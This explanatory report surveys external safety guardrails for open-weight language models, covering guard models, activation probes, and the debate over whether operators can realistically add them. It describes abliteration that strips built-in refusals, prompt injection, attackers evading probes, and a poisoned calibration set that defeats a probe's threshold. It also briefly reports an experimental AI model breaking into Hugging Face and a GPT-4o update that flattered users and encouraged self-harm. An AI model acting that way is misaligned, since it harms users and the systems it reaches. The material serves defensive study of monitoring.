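# Adding external safety guardrails to open-weight AI models: how practical it is and how much skill it takes

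## What open weights and external guardrails are

A large language model turns text into numbers, runs those numbers through billions of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training on an enormous body of text adjusts them until they encode nearly everything the model can do. The word "parameters" technically covers the weights plus some smaller sets of numbers, but most people use the two terms interchangeably. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has the files and a large enough computer can run the model.

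An open-weight model is one whose developer lets the public download its weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). They were posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The site's catalogue, *Models*, had about 3.2 million entries late that month, many of them altered copies of other entries.

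An external guardrail is a check that sits outside the model. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in material such as a model's input and output and decides whether and how to act on it to reduce a risk. It might block the text, change it, or flag it for a person to look at. Most closed models that companies sell over the internet come with some of these checks, such as content filters on input and output (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*), but a download of a model's weights does not include them.

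### Downloading a model and renting one

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", though the press often confuses them. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, whatever training data the developer can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. It also requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, although anyone can download both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the training data information the definition requires. This gap probably matters little for guardrails, because a check needs only the model's text or, at most, its internal numbers, and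 a person with the weights can get both.

The bigger practical difference is who runs the model. With a closed model, the customer's software sends text to the company's machines through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets text back. The company keeps the weights and can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. Someone who runs an open-weight model loads the files onto their own computer or a rented machine in the cloud, and can keep sensitive data away from other companies' servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer then cannot recall the model or make anyone install a fix.

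Open-weight models can also be used through a host, a company that runs them on its own machines and sells access. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists the model at $0.18 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To the customer, this feels much like a closed service, except that the same weights are available elsewhere.

A model's size limits who can realistically run it. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 9.24 billion parameters takes about 18.5 gigabytes, which is more than many home graphics cards can hold. Quantisation means storing the parameters in fewer bits, which makes them less precise. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, offers a model of that size in a mostly 4-bit form that takes 5.8 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would still take around 500 gigabytes.

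### One message through the system

Suppose a bicycle shop runs an open-weight model as a customer assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that her parcel never came, asks for a refund to a new card, and types in the card number.

The input check comes first. A simple rule detects and masks the card number. Then a guard model, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed, finds nothing harmful in the message. If it had labeled the message as not allowed, the main model (the one that answers the customer) would never have received it.

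Next the system fetches the order record and the shop's refund policy and adds them to the message. Fetched text may need a separate check, because a stranger may have planted instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. The main model then produces its first output, a request to use the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the new card as the destination. A check on actions compares this request with the shop's rules before any money moves. The shop only refunds to the card that paid, so the check blocks the request and notifies the main model, which writes an explanation. The output check examines the explanation before the customer sees it.

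NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes much the same route, with one more stage for scripted conversations. Few systems need every stage. Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a copy of Meta's description of its guard model Llama Guard 4, describes the trade-off between checking inputs and checking outputs. An input check stops a bad request before the main model processes it. An output check lets the main model try to answer a bad request harmlessly, and intervenes only if the answer itself is bad. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did, but they also made the whole system refuse more often.

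Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator who shows that reasoning to users needs to check it too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked about hiding mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning described ways to do it.

### How this differs from safeguards inside the model

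The bicycle shop's model would probably decline to write a phishing e-mail even with every external check switched off, because its developer trained safe behaviour into the weights. This behaviour is a built-in safeguard. Developers create it mostly by having people rate the model's answers and by training the model against known tricks. It comes with every copy of the original files, so it needs no installation.

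Anyone who can edit a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards. One method, abliteration, suppresses a model's tendency to refuse while leaving most of its other abilities intact. Wu and colleagues used two abliterated models in their tests because they answer harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. However, those users can download a copy that someone else has already edited. In October 2026, Hugging Face listed an abliterated version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with about 27,000 downloads.

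An external guardrail is a separate program, so editing the main model does not change it. But it does not come with the weights, and whoever runs the system can turn it off without any knowledge of machine learning. Clever attackers can get past both external guardrails and safeguards built into the model, which is one reason developers increasingly combine them.

### Four kinds of external guardrail

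Fixed rules, such as "mask anything that looks like a card number", are the simplest kind of guardrail. They are fast and predictable, and they need little computing power. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that rules work well for clear-cut cases such as keyword matches, but poorly for satire, coded language and fine distinctions.

Guard models with fixed categories are trained on a set list of harms. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code-running tools. Given the question "how do I make a bomb?", it returns "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. ShieldGemma has four categories (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment), and its answer starts with "Yes" or "No", according to Google's *Model Page*. Operators can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*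 explains, so "fixed" is slightly too strong a word. But the training examples followed the original list, and Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how a rule is worded, so I would not assume that a rewritten category works until someone has tested it.

Some guard models follow a policy prompt instead of a built-in list. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model applies them to each message. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight model of this kind, the bicycle shop could write "flag offers to sell stolen bicycles, but allow questions about how to tell whether a used bicycle is stolen". The shop can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI says that ordinary classifiers are faster and cheaper, and that one trained on thousands of examples for a particular task will probably do that task better.

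Frameworks connect checks to each other and to the main model, so the protection they provide depends on the quality of those checks. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, an open-source toolkit, could run the shop's card-number rule and Llama Guard on every incoming message, then a fact check on every answer. Meta's LlamaFirewall does similar work, mainly for agents, which are models that take actions. It includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, a set of classifiers that look for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page defines jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override a model's safety features.

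### An open main model and an open guard model

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard are guard models that are open-weight themselves, but whether a guard model is open is separate from whether the main model is open. A guard that works on text can check text from any model.

So the bicycle shop can combine open and closed models however it likes. It could run an open main model and either check it with Llama Guard or send each message to a closed checking service, such as Mistral's paid moderation API, which François and colleagues list among the tools for open models. It could also rent a closed main model and check it with gpt-oss-safeguard on its own computer, or rent both the main model and the checker.

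An open guard model lets the shop run the check on its own machines, adapt it, and avoid unexpected changes by a supplier. An open main model gives the shop access to the model's internal state. This makes it possible to use an activation probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's internal numbers instead of its text. A good supply of free guard models is not, on its own, a reason to prefer an open main model, because a customer of a closed service can download the same guards.

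### Who can install a guardrail, and who can remove it

Up to four parties are involved. The model developer trains the main model and publishes the weights. The host, if there is one, runs the model and sells access to it. The operator is the person or organisation, such as the bicycle shop in the example, that runs the model directly or through a host and decides what surrounds it. The end user types the messages.

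| Party | Hosted service | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Controls built-in safeguards; controls guardrails only if it is also the host | Controls built-in safeguards in the original files, and nothing after the download |
| Host | Can put checks on every request, and take them off | Plays no part |
| Operator | Can add and remove its own checks, but not the host's | Can add and remove every check |
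| End user | Can do neither | Can do neither, unless the end user is also the operator |

One person or organisation often fills several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and hosts its closed models, so it can impose filters that customers cannot remove. A hobbyist running a model on a laptop is both operator and end user, and can remove any guardrail at will. A guardrail on a self-run model can therefore protect a willing operator from accidents and hostile users, but it cannot restrain the operator. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes more broadly that people can use and modify downloaded models without the developer's oversight.

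### Errors and delay

A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it misses. Too many false positives annoy ordinary users, and too many false negatives let harmful messages through.

Both rates are easy to misread when harmful messages are rare. If the shop gets 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, and its guard has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, the guard catches 16 harmful messages but also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. About three quarters of its 65 flags are therefore on harmless messages.

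Many guard models can produce a score as well as a verdict, which lets the operator trade missed harm against wrongly blocked messages. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes how to do this with an earlier Llama Guard by taking the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its reply, and flagging the message if that probability is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages. Changing the threshold does not make the guard better at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones.

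Latency is the delay that a check adds before the user sees an answer. Output checks are harder to handle because they can only judge text the model has already produced. Either the user waits for the whole answer, or the system shows text as it arrives and may have to take some of it back. Operators can save time by running several checks at once, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes, or by using slow checks only on the messages that need them. In its own systems, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might touch on a priority risk, and sends only that content to the slower reasoning model.

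## Three views on whether open weights make guardrails practical

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines is free to add whatever checks they like around it. People disagree about how much this freedom helps. Some think it makes guardrails practical because operators can choose checks that suit their situation. Others think most operators lack either the skill or the tools to do this. Some researchers worry mainly about people who don't want guardrails at all. These views overlap considerably, and a few people have endorsed more than one.

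### Openness lets operators build the checks they need

The fullest case for openness comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. François and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, wrote up the results and updated them in April 2025. A year before the convening, an open letter from the same organisers, with over 1,800 signatures, had called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

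They start from the premise that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and what they can do with it, and the question often reveals neither. François and colleagues point out that schools and hospitals accept very different levels and kinds of harm. The bicycle shop might want its mechanics to get a straight answer about cutting through a lock, while a school might want the same question flagged. A developer who trains one model for everybody cannot settle in advance how to handle such questions, but an operator can, and one who has the weights controls every layer of the system.

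That control means nobody else can update the model, so a guardrail built around it will be working with the same model until the operator changes it. The operator of an open system can also measure more. Some closed services return a verdict without the probability behind it, so their users can't work out how a filter would perform at other thresholds. François and colleagues named the Azure and GPT-4 interfaces as examples.

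They also compare AI with security software. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most security experts think that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get them anyway. The comparison fits guard models well but a powerful main model less well, because an attacker may have no other way to get one.

Sometimes an operator needs a looser check. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A restriction that makes sense for the general public got in the way of people defending their own systems, who could get around it only because they had a model with different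 restrictions.

OpenAI and ROOST make a similar case for open guard models. ROOST, a project that Columbia and Mozilla launched to build open-source tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that follows a policy prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the company's reasons for releasing it: developers always decide which policy to apply, can read the model's reasoning behind each decision, and can revise the policy without retraining the model. A gaming forum could flag posts about cheating, and a review site could flag reviews that look fake. OpenAI expects this approach to work best where harms change quickly or where an operator has too few examples to train a good classifier.

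ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* adds that organisations do not have to adopt OpenAI's standards, and that nobody can withdraw the model. ROOST counts this permanence as a benefit because a small platform can build on the tool without worrying that the supplier will later take it away. The same permanence alarms people when the model is a powerful main model.

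These reasons support using open guard models, but those also work with a rented closed model. Someone arguing that an open main model makes guardrails more practical would have to show what the bicycle shop gains from having that model's weights too.

### Permission to add a guardrail is not the ability to add one

None of this helps operators who can't, or don't bother to, replace the filters that closed services usually include. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) argues that lower costs, privacy and control are drawing organisations to open-weight models, but that many of these organisations are not addressing the risks.

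François and colleagues, who also make the case for openness, give the most detailed list of the difficulties. Many safety tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, so developers spend time and money connecting them. Toolmakers also categorize harms differently, so a team that wants to combine their datasets may have to relabel them first. New uses create risks faster than the tools can keep up. For example, when clinics began using speech-to-text software to transcribe consultations, researchers found violent remarks and imaginary treatments in the transcripts. Laws add more work, because rules on child abuse material and copyright, as well as the EU's AI Act, can require technical controls on a system's inputs and outputs.

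Choosing a filter is hard too. François and colleagues found no open, standard way to evaluate filters across languages and types of content, so developers have to run their own slow tests. People learned from such tests that Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, appeared to block more content in German than in other languages. Of the 20 filters and frameworks that François and colleagues compared, 13 worked only in English. A filter also takes up memory, and if users start sending different kinds of text, both the filter and the main model may need retraining. François and colleagues call the lack of thorough written guidance a major hurdle to adoption.

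Parts of this list are out of date. Developers at the convening complained that filters came with fixed policies and that they often could not tell why a filter had blocked something. Gpt-oss-safeguard, released six months after the update, partly fixes both problems. But the operator still has to choose a policy, connect the model to the other tools and check its accuracy in German.

Big companies also put far more into their filters than a small operator could. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to its internal version of this reasoning model. The bicycle shop has a much narrower problem and wouldn't need that much, but the figure gives a sense of what customers of a closed service get without having to think about it.

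People who accept that operators face obstacles disagree about what is missing. One answer is finished tools. Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses from member organisations of the AI Alliance, an international group of companies, universities and non-profits, about the state of open-source safety in 2024. The most common request was for better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (software that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) and better guardrails. The same write-up listed ten open-source guardrail projects, so respondents had tools available but lacked good ways of telling which ones worked, and probably lacked tools that worked well enough.

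Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit focused on children and technology, sees a similar gap in written policies for protecting teenagers. "Many times, developers are starting from scratch," he said when OpenAI released a set of ready-made policies in March 2026. The policies cover six topics, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and developers can give them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. François and colleagues want a larger resource of this kind, a practical "cookbook" that would help developers choose policies and tools for their product, language and level of expertise.

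The other answer is skill. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the announcement of those policies, warns that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject expertise and deep knowledge of AI. For example, a rule against encouraging harmful dieting has to cover a teenage wrestler who asks how to make weight by Saturday. Whoever writes it needs to know something about adolescent health and about how the wording will affect the guard model's output.

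If the shortage is of finished tools, a person with no background should do reasonably well with a good package, but if it is of skill, the same person will get poor results and perhaps not notice. OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and urges developers to adapt them to each product's risks and audience, which suggests that tools and skill are both somewhat short. Fitting a check to a particular setting is also the main thing that openness is supposed to make possible, so the benefit its supporters value most may be the one that takes the most skill to get.

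### Guardrails help the willing but cannot contain an open model

A third group of researchers considers the risk that the person running the model will misuse it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out 16 research problems for making open-weight models safer. None is about input or output filters, because the researchers included only safeguards that users cannot trivially disable, and anyone who runs a model can switch its filters off.

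They argue, more fundamentally, that containment requires central control. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues were writing. A guardrail that one operator adds protects only that operator's users, because each operator decides which guardrails, if any, to add to its own copy.

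Casper and colleagues therefore focus mostly on what developers can do before release, while there is only one copy of the model. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can try to train the model to resist later tampering, and test what it can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. They can also release the model in stages and watch how people use it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have similar priorities. Their *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists the choice of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques.

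In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open up a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and should allow more access to models shown to be safe. Having many filters available would matter little in such a decision, because the people who pose the greatest risk would not use them.

Guardrails matter more as open models become more capable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. He concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

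Supporters of openness can fairly reply that some operators want their guardrails to work. François and colleagues complain that the debate concentrates on malicious builders and users and overlooks casual abuse, premature deployment and mistakes by well-meaning developers, which they think account for many of the most pressing risks today. Özcan and colleagues give an example that supports this view. An operator who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own data) can accidentally weaken its built-in safeguards, and standard tests often miss the change. Such an operator has good reason to add a guardrail outside the model.

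### What the three sides agree on

All three sides think filters are worth releasing. Casper and colleagues write that external safeguards "can be very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", and they describe Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard as meaningful contributions. The UK AI Security Institute expects external safeguards to help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and to give other developers something to build into their products. François and colleagues chose a similar scope, limiting their work mainly to unintended harms and misuse by people with little ability, and leaving highly capable attackers for separate study.

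No one in this debate thinks that filters alone are enough. OpenAI recommends several layers of protection. François and colleagues warn operators to plan for both false positives and false negatives, and Casper and colleagues agree with them that managing the risks will take a holistic approach. Kevin Klyman of Stanford co-wrote both papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, another of Casper's co-authors, makes a point similar to the Columbia group's when he says that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

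Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a guardrail is for. The bicycle shop wants to protect its customers and its money, so a filter that catches most problems may be well worth having. A government that wants to stop criminals from using a model gets almost nothing from the same filter. People can agree on both points and still argue about whether guardrails are "practical".

### The factual questions that divide them

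The case for openness and the doubts about operators' abilities also rest on different guesses about how things are in practice. Evidence can settle these, at least partly:

- What does access to the weights add? If an operator only needs a guard that reads text, open weights mainly give control over data and updates. If checks on a model's internal state are much better or cheaper, the case for openness is a lot stronger.
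- How much work and hardware does a guardrail take? A small business can probably spare an afternoon and a graphics card. It can't spare a permanent engineering team, and maintenance may cost more than installation.
- How accurate are ready-made guard models, especially on languages, topics and attacks unlike those in their training data? Easy installation is worth little if the guard misses most harm or blocks a large share of ordinary customers.
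- What can people who do not program achieve? If they can set up a guard and write a policy that works, better packaging may solve most of the problem. If they can install one but cannot tell whether it works, the shortage is of skill.
- What do operators actually run? Openness could make guardrails perfectly feasible and still protect few people, if most operators never add any.

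## What access to the weights adds and what it takes away

Most external guardrails work on text, so they don't need open weights and can also be put around a closed service. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that this is true of both Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails. The case for open weights therefore has to rest on what an operator can't do with text alone.

| What the operator wants | Closed service | Open-weight model on the operator's own machines |
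|---|---|---|
| Checks on the text of messages and answers | Yes | Yes |
| The probabilities behind the main model's output | Only if the provider shares them | Yes |
| An activation probe | Only the provider can run one | Yes, with extra software |
| Retraining the main model | Only in the ways the provider allows | Yes |
| Messages that never leave the operator's machines | No, even if the guard is local | Yes |
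| A version that doesn't change without notice | Only if the provider keeps it available | Yes |

Some of these differences matter little for guardrails. An operator needs the guard's probabilities, not the main model's, to choose the guard's threshold, and an open guard model provides them whichever main model it checks. The operator can also retrain an open guard on its own examples without changing the main model.

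Privacy is a more solid advantage. A local guard can block or mask a message before it goes to a closed service, but the provider still receives whatever the guard lets through. François and colleagues mention PAPILLON, a partial workaround that uses local open models to write queries for a closed model without including private data. An operator who can't send out any customer data has to run the main model locally too.

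Having the weights also lets an operator control when the model is updated, which is useful because a guardrail tested on one version may not suit the next. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a host has less control, since the host may change the version and usually returns only text. Unlike a customer of a closed service, they can later move the model to their own machine.

### How an activation probe works

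An activation probe is the main kind of guardrail that a customer of a closed service can't build. When a model processes a message, it passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. They encode a lot about the text, often including whether it asks for something harmful. A probe is a small classifier that picks out this information. Building a simple one takes five steps:

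1. Collect examples and label them. The bicycle shop might gather a few hundred attempts to get another customer's address, along with a few hundred ordinary questions about deliveries.
2. Run each example through the main model and record the hidden state, h, at one layer. The probe can use the state at the last token or an average over all the tokens.
3. Fit one weight for each number in h, plus a single extra number, b, called the bias. The fitted weights form a list, w, which is separate from the main model's own weights. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the w and b that best give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores.
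4. Score each new message with sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Choose a threshold. One common way is to score a set of harmless messages and set the threshold so that it flags only 1% of them.

With three numbers instead of 4,096, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives 0, whose sigmoid is 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would flag this message, but 0.6 would let it through. Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so people usually fit probes at many layers and keep the one that does best on examples not used for fitting.

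Probes add little computation because the main model has to compute its hidden states anyway. A probe needs only a few thousand extra multiplications, while a guard model needs billions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two methods gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The combined system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model.

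Google now uses such probes to protect Gemini, a closed model. Anyone with a model's weights can do this, so publishing the weights lets outsiders use probes too.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short messages did badly on long ones. If a probe averages over a long document, one harmful paragraph barely affects the result. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average worked better, but their methods still did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the probe.

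### The skill it takes to run a probe

Someone who knows Python and a little statistics can fit a probe fairly easily, but running it on live traffic is harder. Busy servers use software such as vLLM, which gains speed by processing many users' messages together. It puts the numbers from these messages into one big table, whose arrangement changes at every step. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes an open-source add-on, says the standard vLLM package gave no access to important internal states. According to Khatri, a team that wanted to use a probe in vLLM had to alter the serving software, write separate code for each model design, and work out which numbers belonged to which user.

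Mistakes in this work may not produce an error message. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, for example, the obvious place to read the hidden state contains only part of it. A probe connected there would still produce scores, but they would be wrong.

Undercurrent, the free library that Khatri describes, handles much of this. The operator writes a short configuration file that names the layer, the token and the probe, and a very simple probe needs only three lines of code. The operator also chooses whether the system will "fail open" (let the answer continue unchecked) or "fail closed" (stop the answer) if the probe takes too long to respond.

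Undercurrent does not include trained probes, so the operator still needs labelled examples. It also relies on undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version at a time, so the operator may have to delay routine software updates. On vLLM, pausing one message until its probe finishes holds up every other message in the batch. A small shop could avoid the vLLM problems by using Undercurrent with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which handles one message at a time, but it would still need a programmer.

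### What NeuroFilter achieved

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) builds probes for assistants with access to private records. An insurance agent handling a claim may need a customer's policy details but shouldn't see notes meant for the customer's doctor. A filter that looks for sensitive words can't tell which disclosures are appropriate, so NeuroFilter looks for signs that the person is trying to get information they shouldn't have. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and stops the model before it answers if the probe's score is too high.

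For one test, Das and Fioretto wrote 80 prompts about insurance records, half of them attacks, and combined each prompt with 200 invented customer profiles. They trained the probe on 70% of the 16,000 combinations and tested on the rest. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe caught every attack and flagged no harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4, given the same privacy rules, also caught every attack but wrongly flagged about 76% of the harmless prompts.

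This comparison probably makes probes look better than they are. No combination of prompt and profile appeared in both training and testing, but the same prompt could apparently appear in both with different profiles. The probe was also trained on thousands of examples of this exact task, while Llama Guard was given only a description of it. None of the other methods was a small text classifier trained on the same examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the hidden states and how much from training on the task.

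The speed results are easier to interpret. The probe added 0.055 milliseconds, and Llama Guard 4 added 381 milliseconds. In a similar test with a larger model, a complete answer took about 6.03 seconds with or without the probe and 6.41 seconds with Llama Guard 4. A customer would hardly notice the difference, but the cost would be noticeable to an operator handling millions of messages. When there was an attack to stop, the probe was a bit slower than Llama Guard 4 (632 milliseconds against 549), because it could not run until the large main model had processed the prompt.

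Das and Fioretto also adapted the method to attackers who work gradually over a conversation. Let a_t be the hidden state after turn t. The change during that turn is v_t = a_t − a_(t−1), which they call the activation velocity. They fit a probe to these changes and add up its scores:

C_t = v_1·w + v_2·w + … + v_t·w

The intermediate states cancel out, so C_t equals (a_t − a_0)·w, where a_0 is the starting state. C_t therefore measures how far the conversation has moved the model in a suspicious direction. The system flags the conversation when C_t passes a threshold.

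This version was trained on 40 conversations and tested on another 40. It caught every attack within three turns, while Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of them. In a harder test, attackers split a harmful request into questions that each looked innocent. The probes' accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% on the six models tested.

The probes also kept working on quantised models, which is useful for small operators. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, probes at all but the earliest layers were more than 90% accurate at 4, 8 and 16 bits per parameter.

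### A probe knows one job

A probe trained for one purpose can work poorly for another. Das and Fioretto trained a probe to detect harmful requests in general and tried it on the insurance prompts. Its accuracy never exceeded 65% at any layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also found that the weights of their insurance probe and those of a probe for private calendar information pointed in unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of zero. An operator who adds a new service may therefore have to collect a new set of examples.

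Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a probe from only about ten pairs of examples, each with one case that follows a rule and one that breaks it. They averaged the hidden states of each group and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. They also needed some further labelled cases to choose the layer and the threshold.

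AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 on cases like its training examples. On types of case not included in those examples, its average fell to 0.728, the same as for a simple model that used only which words appeared.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that their probe did not apply the rule it was given. In one type of case, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that required deletion within 90 days. When they deleted the rule from such cases or replaced it with an unrelated one, the probe did just as well. It seemed to recognise cases that sounded like violations. The fast guard models they tested had the same fault, so switching to a text guard would not necessarily fix it, but models that reasoned step by step did better. If the bicycle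 shop changes its refund policy, it can't expect an existing probe to enforce the new one.

### When the main model changes

A probe also depends on the exact model it was built for. When Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and used them on its chat version, most became less accurate. They advise retraining probes whenever an operator fine-tunes the main model.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a problem harder to notice. They built probes for publicly available models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold, making 18 such comparisons across 16 updates.

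The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a basic model with its chat version. The other nine mostly involved newer releases of chat models or later stages of their training, and the rate at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what an operator would do, but Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

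In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the bicycle shop gets 980 harmless messages, the number of false alarms would rise from about 10 to about 148. The owner would at least find out quickly, because customers would complain. Missed harmful prompts are harder to spot. After one update to a Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The probe also flagged fewer harmless prompts than before, so from the outside it would seem to have improved.

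AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, would not have revealed either failure, because it depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. The ranking hardly changed, and AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, but the scores themselves shifted. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts cross the old threshold.

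This also makes the problem easy to repair. The operator can keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model, and set a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between about 0.98% and 1.02%. The stored prompts have to be trustworthy, though. When the researchers put ten carefully chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

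The repair also does not make a weak probe strong. In the comparison where false alarms rose most, the probe originally caught only about 40% of harmful prompts, and 35% after the repair.

Shire and Kim assume that someone else decides when the model is updated. An operator who runs an open-weight model can keep the old version until the new threshold is ready, which prevents much of the trouble as long as somebody remembers to do the check.

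Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offer a way to move a probe to a different model without labelling new examples. Hidden states from two models aren't directly comparable, because each model arranges the numbers in them differently and may use more or fewer of them. The researchers therefore run a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, through both models and describe each new message by how far its hidden states are from those of each anchor. A message may be close to anchor 12 and far from anchor 87 in two very different models, so a probe trained on these distances can work on both.

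Probes transferred within a group of six fairly similar models kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. For safety monitoring, their AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set of prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. On two models outside this group, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored between 0.575 and 0.726. Those estimates are uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers to test on, but a shop should not rely on a probe that might be barely better than guessing.

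Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they limited false positives to 10%, which is closer to how an operator would use a probe. Anyone who transferred a probe would still have to choose a threshold for the new model and test it.

### What the operator loses

However, an operator who downloads a model gives up the built-in filters, central monitoring and recall of bad versions that a closed service can provide. François and colleagues note that closed services may also rewrite a user's prompt before the model receives it, and the operator loses this protection too. Without central monitoring, operators get no warning when another operator is attacked.

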